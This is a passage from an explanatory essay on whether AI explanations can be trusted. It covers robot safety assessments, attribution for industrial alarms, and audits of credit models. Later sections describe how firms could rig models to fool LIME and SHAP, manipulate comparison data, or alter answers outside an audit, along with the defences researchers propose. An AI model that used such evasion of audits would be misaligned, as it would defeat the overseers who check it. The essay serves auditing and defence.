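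Timing matters as well. The 2025 editions of the main robot safety standards, ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2, cover applications in which a robot slows or stops as a person comes closer. A simple form of the distance calculation is

$$S = K\,T + C,$$

where $K$ is the person's speed, $T$ is the time the system needs to detect the person and stop the arm, and $C$ is a margin for things like an outstretched hand. At a usual walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a total time of 0.6 seconds, the robot must begin to react when the person is at least 0.96 metres away, plus the margin. (A fuller calculation adds the distance the arm travels.) If the network takes half a second longer to recognise somebody carrying a large box, that person gets another 0.8 metres closer. Average detection time is therefore not enough for a safety case, which needs the slowest times that can reasonably occur.

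ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, applies this approach to AI. It classifies uses of AI by their influence on safety, and AI technologies by how far existing methods can justify their use. It also describes designs in which a conventional component supervises a learned one. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

The safest arrangement in the robot cell would be to rely on the scanner to stop the arm and use the network only to slow it earlier, so that the robot makes fewer abrupt stops. If the network then missed someone, that would delay work but wouldn't endanger anyone.

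Explanations of the network's decisions are not part of any of these calculations, but they support them indirectly by helping engineers choose which conditions to test. If saliency maps show that the network responds to the floor markings around a person, the engineers can repeat their tests on an unmarked floor.

### What a misleading explanation could hide from an assessor

Suppose the manufacturer shows a notified body 200 saliency maps in which the bright area covers a worker's upper body. The assessor may conclude that the network recognises people, but if almost everyone in the training images wore an orange safety vest, the network may have learned to recognise vests. The maps would look much the same in both cases, because the vest covers the upper body.

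The detection rate could also hide the problem. If 98% of the people in the test images wear vests, and the network detects all of them but only half of the others, its overall rate is 99%, yet a visitor without a vest would have a 50% chance of being missed. The assessor could discover this by asking for separate results for people without vests, or by walking into the cell without a vest while the arm is disconnected.

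Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation maps hardly depend on the model. Such a map could therefore trace a worker's outline clearly and look reassuring even if the network had learned nothing about people. The manufacturer might choose the method in good faith because its maps are the sharpest.

The choice of which cases to explain can also mislead. Manufacturers tend to explain successful detections, but the assessor most needs to know about the people the network missed. Maps of missed people are harder to interpret because they may show only faint, scattered marks.

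A misleading explanation would do the most damage if the manufacturer used it to argue that two safeguards were independent. Suppose the manufacturer replaced the laser scanner with a second neural network and submitted maps showing that one network responds to heads and the other to legs. Both networks might still fail in the same dim light, and multiplying their error rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that both miss a person. The assessor should ask for tests that run both networks as the light gradually dims, and count how often they miss the same person.

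## Fault and intrusion alarms in industrial plants

Plant engineers want explanations whether or not a law requires them. An alarm shows that something is wrong, but a plant may have dozens or hundreds of components, and someone has to decide which pump, valve or sensor to inspect. The law requires machine builders to keep records for the authorities, but that requirement doesn't help with this decision.

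*ASTRO* (2026), which presents an alarm system for industrial plants, argues that operators need to understand an alert before acting on it, or they risk a costly false shutdown. In Communications of the ACM, Subhash Lakshminarayana, who studies industrial control systems at the University of Warwick, called the lack of explanations a major barrier to using machine-learning detectors in real systems.

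### From a stuck sensor to a repair order

Suppose the level sensor in a water plant's first tank sticks at a low reading. The controller, a small computer that runs the valves and pumps by fixed rules, reacts as if the tank were nearly empty. It opens the inlet valve and stops the pump that sends water to the second tank. The first tank overflows while the second runs dry.

A detector monitors all the signals. Engineers have trained it on normal operation to predict the next value of each signal from recent values. If $x_j$ is the actual value of signal $j$, $\hat{x}_j$ is the prediction and there are $n$ signals, the overall error is

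$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2.$$

The alarm sounds when $E$ passes a threshold that normal operation almost never reaches. With five signals and a threshold of 4, the squared errors might look like this:

| Signal | Just after the sensor sticks | Five minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Level, first tank | 9 | 2 |
| Inlet valve | 1 | 4 |
| Pump to second tank | 1 | 4 |
| Flow to second tank | 0 | 6 |
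| Level, second tank | 0 | 9 |
| Overall error $E$ | 2.2 | 5.0 |

The alarm therefore sounds only after five minutes. By then, the second tank's level has the largest prediction error, and the faulty sensor's error has dropped to the smallest because its reading has not changed for five minutes and is easy to predict.

The simplest attribution ranks the signals by these errors and would lead to a repair order for the second tank's level sensor. The technician would find that sensor working and the tank almost empty, and would then have to trace the problem back through the pump and the control rules. With a correct attribution, she would have gone straight to the first tank, where she could have compared its sensor's reading with the actual water level.

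*From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) analyses a similar incident, in which an attacker targets a feed tank's level sensor and the tank overflows. Its method identifies the signals most strongly linked to the anomaly. Working out which signal affected which also required the control rules and the order of events.

### How often the first suspect is the right one

Earlier research suggested that ranking by error works well. One evaluation traced eight of ten attacks to the right component, but the data set contained 32 attacks. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, ran a much larger test with 156 manipulations of sensors, valves and pumps. Sixty-seven came from SWaT and WADI, two real water testbeds in Singapore whose operators tampered with the equipment and recorded what they did. The other 89 came from a simulated chemical plant.

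The manipulated component had the largest error at the moment of the alarm in 39% of the attacks detected by the best of three neural networks, and in 24% of those detected by the worst. The figures for two statistical detectors were lower, at 18% and 8%, probably because these detectors model each signal separately. In 28% to 34% of the attacks that the neural networks detected, the manipulated component was not even among the ten with the largest errors.

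With the neural networks, the right component was on average 14% to 19% of the way down the list. That would be between seventh and tenth place among SWaT's 51 signals. Fung and colleagues then tried more elaborate methods, including saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security software. These did worse at the moment of the alarm, with average positions between 19% and 26%.

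The timing of the alarms was one cause. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down the plant's reverse-osmosis stage. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when many other signals had also drifted. An alarm can also come too early for a good attribution. The networks use the last 50 readings, so ten seconds into an attack, about 40 of those readings still come from normal operation. With one network, 52 of 103 detections came in the first 50 seconds and 41 came after 100 seconds. Only ten came in between, when attributions were usually most accurate.

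When the 50 readings began with the attack, LEMNA's average position with that network improved from 25% to 11%. An operator can't select readings this way during an incident because she doesn't know when it began. An engineer could do it afterwards by trying different starting times in the data historian, the database that stores past readings. With this timing, SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps worked about as well on attacks the detector had missed as on those it had caught, so they could also help if somebody noticed a fault before the alarm went off.

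The kind of component mattered too. These are the average positions with the same network and the better-timed readings, where 0% is the top of the list:

| Manipulated component | Ranking by error | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 16% | 18% | 9% |
| Valve or pump with a continuous setting | 31% | 6% | 3% |
| Valve or pump with fixed states, such as on and off | 33% | 28% | 29% |

The methods probably struggle with the last group because they treat "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale. Small manipulations were also harder to trace than large ones. Averaging three methods (error, saliency map and LEMNA) worked better than using any of them alone, and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. That delay is reasonable for a slow-filling tank, but perhaps not for an overheating reactor.

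Fung and colleagues also asked seven practitioners to rate the usefulness of such lists from 1 to 5. A list of ten signals that left out the one responsible 5% of the time scored 4.3. When it left that signal out 40% of the time, it scored 1.6, less than the 2.4 for a list of all 34 signals in the example. Seven people are too few for firm conclusions, but their answers suggest that a short list that is often wrong can be worse than none. *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025), a later study of operators' views, recommends interactive pilot projects to demonstrate how transparent a model is.

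### Newer results from the same water plant

SHAP's problem with invented loan applicants also occurs in plants. If it replaces a tank's level with a reading from a time when the inlet valve was closed, although the valve is now open, the detector has to judge a combination that the plant never produces. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, take the replacement from periods of normal operation in which the other signals looked similar. Signal $j$ receives the share

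$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(W) - f(W_{j \leftarrow k})\bigr],$$

where $W$ is the recent data from the whole plant, $f$ is the detector's anomaly score, and $W_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the same data with signal $j$ copied from the $k$-th most similar normal period. They used three such periods. A signal gets a large share if replacing it with normal readings makes the anomaly score fall.

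On SWaT, the three top-ranked signals included 54% of the true causes. ShaTS, an earlier Shapley method for data recorded over time, reached 39%, and a standard version of SHAP reached 5.5%. Picking three of the 51 signals at random would find 5.9%, so standard SHAP was no better than guessing, even though the detector it was explaining caught 90% of the anomalous data. SHAP did much better in the 2024 study, which applied it differently. An engineer therefore can't judge an attribution tool by its method's name or by the detector's accuracy.

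Mishra and colleagues also tested their method on an operating blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. They report that it consistently found the cause of both artificial faults and past faults that experts had labelled. The furnace data are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check this result.

A method may identify the right part of the plant but the wrong component. *ShaTS* (2025) describes an attack on a valve in SWaT's first stage, where ShaTS attributed the alarm to the tank's level sensor and SHAP attributed it to a flow meter. Both components were in the first stage, so a technician would at least have started in the right stage. For an attack on a valve in the fifth stage, ShaTS attributed the alarm to a pressure sensor in that stage, but SHAP again attributed it to the flow meter in the first.

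*Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) looks for the affected subsystem, which is easier to identify than the exact component. In eight of eleven SWaT cases, its list of suspects included at least one subsystem that had been attacked. A longer list is more likely to include one.

### Predicting when a part will fail

Predictive maintenance uses similar data to estimate how long a part will last, so that a company can replace it before it breaks. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of such estimates from small neural networks on simulated aircraft engines. Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which blanks out a few readings at a time and measures how the estimate changes, both highlighted readings that mattered. Blanking out the 20% of readings they ranked highest changed the predicted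 remaining life by about 35 flight cycles.

They also tried attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each moment in the data. Blanking out the readings with the highest weights changed the prediction by only 13 cycles. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the attention weights came from a different network. But in this test the weights could identify only a time, not a sensor, so they would be little use for a repair order anyway.

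Adding slight noise to the readings hardly changed any of the rankings (a correlation of 0.98). Retraining the same type of network from a different random start changed them much more, with correlations of 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. A company that retrains its model every month might therefore inspect a different part after an update, although nothing in the engine had changed. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) found that SHAP values were stable under noise for fault detectors but very sensitive to it for a neural network that modelled energy.

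### What a wrong attribution costs

The most common harm is probably lost time. If each check takes 20 minutes and the faulty part is eighth on the list, the technician finishes checking it after two hours and 40 minutes. Blast furnace processes run over several hours, and Mishra and colleagues note that discovering a problem late means irreversible loss of material and wasted energy.

Staff may also isolate the wrong part. If they shut off a healthy standby pump because the attribution wrongly pointed to it, the plant has no backup when the failing main pump stops. In the worst case, the real fault goes unrepaired because everyone thinks it has been fixed. For example, a technician might replace a worn seal on the pump she was sent to inspect and close the repair order, leaving the real fault, a stuck sensor, in place.

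### When somebody wants the alarm misread

Those errors are accidental, but an intruder could benefit from the same confusion if staff repaired a healthy pump while the attack continued. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) warned that attackers might manipulate the explanations that security software produces. Its tests covered malware and software flaws, not industrial plants.

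An attacker can make attributions less accurate. In the 2024 study, LEMNA placed the right component on average about 7% of the way down its ranking when a single component had been manipulated, and 25% when several had been manipulated at once. The researchers also tested less conspicuous false readings on five sensors in the simulated chemical plant. With one network, the average delay before the alarm rose from 200 to 1,232 seconds, and the right component fell from 12% to 55% of the way down LEMNA's ranking, which is no better than chance.

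Making an attribution useless is easier than steering it towards a chosen healthy component. The evidence for deliberate steering comes from other fields and includes the altered truck photograph and the credit model that decided by gender. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) left a model unchanged and manipulated only the comparison data. In fairness audits, this reduced the apparent importance of a sensitive characteristic by up to 90%. Attributions in plants also depend on comparison data, so they may have the same weakness, but none of these studies demonstrates it there.

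According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the FBI found manipulated data on operators' displays after attacks on US facilities, including water and energy systems. The attackers falsified the displays, not AI explanations, but if false readings also reach the detector, an attribution calculated from them may be wrong too.

CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that false data could hide an attack or cause so many false alarms that operators stop responding to them. It recommends protecting the data historian. Doing so would also protect the normal readings that many attribution methods use for comparison.

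### What official guidance asks for

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), lists lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and recovery slower. It advises operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its decisions and to explore interpretable models. But it says that whether current explanation techniques are adequate for such plants is "an open question", and the results from SWaT support that caution.

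The agencies put more weight on human oversight. They want plants to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to log the AI's inputs and outputs. Staff should learn to check its output against other sensors or their own observations. In the stuck-sensor example, someone who looked into the first tank would see the overflow regardless of the attribution.

Operators should also know how many false alarms to expect for each real one. If a detector checks the plant every minute and is wrong once in a thousand checks, it produces about 43 false alarms in a 30-day month. In a plant with one real fault a month, a technician who gets an alarm has good reason to doubt it, and a convincing but wrong explanation could lead her to search for a fault that doesn't exist.

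CISA and its partners are firmer about language models, which they conclude "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The system described in *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mostly keeps within that limit. It compares readings with ranges learned from normal operation, and a language model suggests possible causes and what the operator should check. The model can't overrule the detector in clear cases, but it helps judge ambiguous ones, where a fluent wrong answer would be hardest to notice.

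Under the guidance, plants should also set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, and plan how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. The fallback can be conventional automation or manual control, but plants may not be able to sustain manual control for long. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, as reported in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills further, so plants need to keep practising fault-finding without it.

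## Ways to check whether an explanation is true

A lender can avoid inaccurate explanations by using a model that people can read, as Rudin recommends. The main objection is that such a model may predict less well, and researchers have measured the difference on credit data.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, held a contest in 2018 with data on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that a model of two rules, each with three conditions, was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. This model won first place after FICO tested the explanations by asking data scientists to use them to work out what the model would predict.

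In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe a more flexible model that they entered in the same contest. It groups 23 inputs into themes, scores each theme and combines the scores. From their results, they cautiously suggest that such a model can be as accurate as a black box. Rudin co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent test of her argument.

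The gap between simple and complex models can be wider. A common measure is AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. Guessing scores 0.5. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports results on Taiwanese credit card data that imply an AUC of 0.719 for logistic regression, the standard scorecard method, and 0.775 for XGBoost, a complex model built from many decision trees. At those scores, XGBoost would correctly rank about six more of every 100 such pairs of borrowers.

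But logistic regression is only one kind of readable model. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Plotting the curve $f_j$ for card use shows that the model penalises both very low and very high use, which a straight line can't represent. Some versions of the model add terms for pairs of inputs. On 40 data sets from various fields, 16 of them artificial, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found a mean AUC of 0.919 for EBMs and 0.917 for XGBoost. The two were nearly equal on the 24 real data sets.

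Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, used SHAP to pick the ten most useful inputs for a model of peer-to-peer loans, then trained readable models on those ten. These models performed comparably to an XGBoost model that used all the inputs. This is safer than using SHAP to write letters to applicants. If SHAP picks the wrong inputs, the bank will notice that the new model predicts less well, but the model's explanations will still be true.

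A lender can also keep a complex model but constrain how inputs affect its predictions, so that, for example, more missed payments never lower the predicted risk. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared models with and without such constraints on five data sets. The constraints typically lowered AUC by less than 0.2% on large data sets and by 2% to 3% on smaller ones with many constrained inputs. They prevent letters that misstate the direction of a factor's effect, but the model still needs a post-hoc explanation.

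Kanziga and colleagues tried another compromise, adding a complex correction to a logistic regression. It matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data, but the correction affected some people's predictions much more than others. On East African data about who has a bank account, rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a mostly opaque prediction, and people with little schooling were 32 points more likely than the better educated. Part of these gaps may come from the researchers' formula, which tends to class a prediction as opaque when the logistic regression gives a low probability.

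### Objections to readable models

Rudin discusses several objections to readable models. Firms earn money from secret models, and she sees no solution to this except regulation. Readable models also take more expertise and computing time to build, but she replies that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. Some people also fear that applicants would game a published formula. She answers that applicants should have to become more creditworthy to raise a well-designed score. Paying off a debt does make them more creditworthy, but an applicant could also raise the score by moving the debt to a relative's card for a month.

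Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 10% for a form with ten.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would only require firms to report the accuracy of their readable alternatives. This reporting would cost a bank little and give supervisors a figure to ask about, but a bank that wanted to keep its black box could deliberately build a poor alternative.

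If the lender keeps a readable model secret, the applicant still depends on the letter for an explanation. Even a simple weighted sum can give three different leading reasons, depending on what the applicant is compared with.

### Testing an explanation of a complex model

Reading an explanation carefully is not a reliable check. In an experiment by Schneider and colleagues, described by Baniecki and Biecek, manipulated explanations deceived many of the 140 people who judged whether a model had classified film reviews correctly.

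An auditor can change an applicant's income by a few dollars, compute the explanation again, and count how many of the four listed reasons remain. This takes only a few extra runs of the model. Developers can also train a neural network to give stable explanations by penalising it when similar cases get different ones, although this takes more computing time. Some newer methods can guarantee that no change within set limits will produce a very different explanation. But a stable explanation can still be false: a letter that blamed every refusal on income would pass this test even when income was not the reason.

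An auditor can replace the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the score changes, as in FinRegLab's substitution test. This can show that a stated reason has no effect on the score, but it can't rank several true reasons.

A related test measures fidelity near one applicant. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) created 1,000 slightly altered copies of each case and counted how often LIME's simple model agreed with the real model on them. But a high score can be meaningless. If the applicant is far below the passing mark, the bank's model rejects all 1,000 copies, so any explanation that predicts rejection every time scores 100%, whatever reasons it lists.

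Yadav and colleagues therefore also tested a version of LIME that varies the applicant's details in different ways until the decision changes, then explains the nearest case it finds where the decision changes. This explanation is more likely to be about what separates approval from refusal, but it describes someone slightly different from the applicant.

A model can be rigged to behave well on the invented applicants that LIME and SHAP use, so several defences restrict which applicants these methods can invent. Baniecki and Biecek describe a defence by Carmichael and Scheirer that compares each invented case with the most similar real ones and discards the invented cases that look unrealistic. This largely restored the true explanation for a model rigged to hide its use of race. Shrotri and colleagues let the user specify which combinations LIME may try. If the restricted explanation differs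 sharply from the ordinary one, the model may be rigged.

These defences require data on real applicants and a judgement about what counts as realistic. A restricted SHAP can also assign importance to an input that the model never uses. AXE avoids invented applicants, but it tests only the reasons an auditor thinks of. Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defence against backdoors or against tampering with the data used to produce an explanation.

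A lender that declares its method and reference group in advance can't pick a different comparison for each applicant. In an example from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a recent serious delinquency is the leading reason when the applicant is compared with a broad sample of people near the passing mark, but not when the applicant is compared with some other groups.

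Hinns and colleagues want firms to declare how long a program may search, as well as the random seeds. They want the limit given in steps instead of minutes because a faster computer would get further in the same time. Declaring these takes almost no effort, but an auditor who reruns the declared procedure still can't tell what else the firm tried first.

### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

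Most of these tests require someone outside the firm to run the model, and what that person can establish depends on what the firm provides.

| What the auditor receives | What she can establish | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to her test cases | Whether those answers treat groups differently | Whether customers get the same answers |
| Production logs of decisions and letters | What the bank decided and what it told people | What a different income or address would have changed |
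| The model and the explanation program | Whether she can reproduce a letter, and whether the listed reasons affect the score | Which other models and methods the bank rejected |

With both the logs and the model, the auditor can run past applications through the model and compare its decisions with those in the logs. If they differ, the bank has given her the wrong model. Matching decisions don't prove she has the right one, because two models can make the same decision about every real applicant but different decisions about the invented ones that SHAP uses. So she should also recompute the explanations and compare them with the letters.

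Even an honest set of answers covers only the people the auditor checked. Verma and colleagues calculated in 2026 how much a company could change afterwards. Suppose a bank keeps its decisions about the $B$ people in the audit and can change all the others. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions it would have to reverse to make the gap between two groups as wide as possible, and $s$ the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses, the bank can widen the gap by at least

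$$\frac{N - B}{s}.$$

In the earlier example, the bank approved 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women. It could widen the gap by approving the 200 refused men and refusing the 250 approved women, so $N$ is 450. For an audit of 400 people, the formula gives (450 − 400)/500, which is the 10 percentage points mentioned earlier.

This assumes that the auditor checks only people from among those 450. Such a sample would give a badly distorted picture of the bank's present decisions, and an auditor normally has to report on those too. Suppose she must check equal numbers of men and women, and the gap in her sample must be within 5 points of the true one. For groups of equal size, the limit becomes

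$$\frac{N - \tfrac{B}{2}(1+t)}{s},$$

where $t$ is the true gap plus the tolerance, here 0.10 + 0.05. The same 400 checks now leave the bank 44 points instead of 10. An auditor might do better to draw two samples, one to measure the present gap and another to limit later changes.

Simple models give a bank less room to manipulate an audit. When Verma and colleagues used logistic regression on the COMPAS data, auditing more than about 50 people left little scope for manipulation. A weighted sum can't easily memorise the audited answers and behave differently elsewhere, as a large neural network can. Being easier to audit, as well as to read, is another argument for simple models. These calculations concern approval gaps rather than explanations, but a bank could exploit unchecked explanation letters in a similar way.

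### Comparing the firm's answers with a second source

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* proves that an auditor who relies only on the firm's own answers can't detect manipulation if the altered answers pass her test. She needs a second source that the firm doesn't control, such as what its customers see.

The two sources rarely match perfectly. A firm's audit interface might list each person's sex, while the public one shows only a first name, so the auditor has to guess the sex from the name. Some mismatches will then be her own errors. If her matching is right with probability $p$ and the firm has changed a share $\gamma$ of its answers, the expected share of mismatches is

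$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p).$$

If matching is right 94% of the time, an honest firm would produce about 6 mismatches in 100 comparisons. A firm that changed a fifth of its answers would produce about 24, far more than errors in matching the names would explain.

But if the firm could persuade the auditor that her matching was right only 76% of the time, she would expect 24 mismatches even from an honest firm. She therefore has to measure the accuracy of her matching with outside data, such as a census, and never with figures from the firm.

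In a simulation with census data, a model gave favourable results to women only 24% as often as to men, when the rule required 80%. The firm could appear to comply by changing about a third of the unfavourable answers about women. With 750 queries in total, 127 cross-checks gave the auditor a 70% chance of detecting the changed answers. About 340 cross-checks raised that to 100%, but made the auditor's estimate of the unfairness much less precise.

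The study dealt with decisions, but the same comparison would work for explanations. An auditor could ask a bank to explain 200 past refusals and compare its answers with the refusal letters she obtained from the applicants. This would expose a bank that computed special explanations for the audit, but not one that gave the auditor and the applicants the same false reasons.

### Proving that an explanation came from the model

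A bank may refuse to let anyone examine its model because the model is a trade secret. With cryptography, it can prove something about the model without revealing it. In Yadav and colleagues' system, this takes three steps:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the bank can't later find different weights that fit it. The settings for LIME can be committed to in the same way or made public.
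2. For each applicant, the bank sends the decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank computed both with the committed weights and settings, and reveals nothing else about the weights.
3. The applicant's software checks the proof.

The system also prevents the bank from rerunning LIME with different random seeds until it gets an explanation it likes. The bank commits to one random number in advance, the applicant sends another, and their sum determines the altered copies of the input that LIME uses.

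Producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors, and checking one took about 0.12 seconds. The version that first finds the nearest change of decision took nearly five minutes. At a minute and a half per proof, a bank with a million refusals a year would need about three such servers running constantly.

The models were tiny, though. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the forests had five or six trees. A commercial credit model may have hundreds of trees, and its proofs would probably take much longer. Rounding the weights so that the proof software could handle them also lowered the neural networks' accuracy by about one percentage point.

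The proof rules out the bank using one model for decisions and another for explanations. It doesn't show that LIME gives the right reasons. The credit model that decided by gender could pass even though its explanation gave loan payments as the main reason, because LIME produces that reason when the bank runs it correctly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and point to separate research on proving how a firm trained its model. The proof also wouldn't show whether the bank had tried 50 models before committing to one, or had entered the wrong income for the applicant.

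The study of two-source audits notes that regulation doesn't yet support zero-knowledge proofs. In a dispute like CK's, such a proof could show a court that the company had applied its secret formula to her data, but the court would still have to decide how much of the formula she needed to see.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

A car like NVIDIA's plans a new path about ten times a second, so it can't spend a minute proving each one. A cheaper safeguard is to make its record tamper-evident. The recorder computes a fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry. It includes the previous fingerprint in the calculation:

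$$h_t = H(r_t,\, h_{t-1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the new entry, $H$ is the fingerprint function and $h_{t-1}$ is the fingerprint before it. If the manufacturer later removes one second from the log, none of the later fingerprints match.

The manufacturer could recompute all the fingerprints, so somebody else has to hold copies. If each car sent one 32-byte fingerprint a minute to the approval authority, it would send about 46 kilobytes a day when driven around the clock. The authority would learn nothing about the journey, but it could use the fingerprints to check any log the manufacturer hands over after a crash. A lock on the diagnostic port would not let the authority check the manufacturer in this way.

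When a company says it has no data, as Tesla did in the *Benavides* case, fingerprints could also show that a recording once existed, though they couldn't restore it. A fingerprint protects only what the recorder received, so if a dirty camera missed a pedestrian, the log will contain the same error.

Investigators therefore also need readings that don't depend on the same sensors or the same company. Exponent had to rely on Cruise's own data. An investigator who downloads the recorder's data herself, soon after the crash, avoids part of that problem. In the robot cell, the laser scanner could keep its own log with a synchronised clock. If the scanner registered somebody at 10:04:07 and the network gave "person" a score of 0.03 at the same moment, an investigator could tell that the network had probably missed a worker, even if nobody had saved the image. This adds little cost if the cell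 already has a scanner.

A measurement from outside the system can contradict an explanation without showing why the system acted. If the van's dashboard camera shows only a poster at the bus shelter, the explanation "Slowing for a pedestrian" is wrong about what was on the street. It may still accurately describe what the software detected, but the investigator can check that only against the recorded detections.
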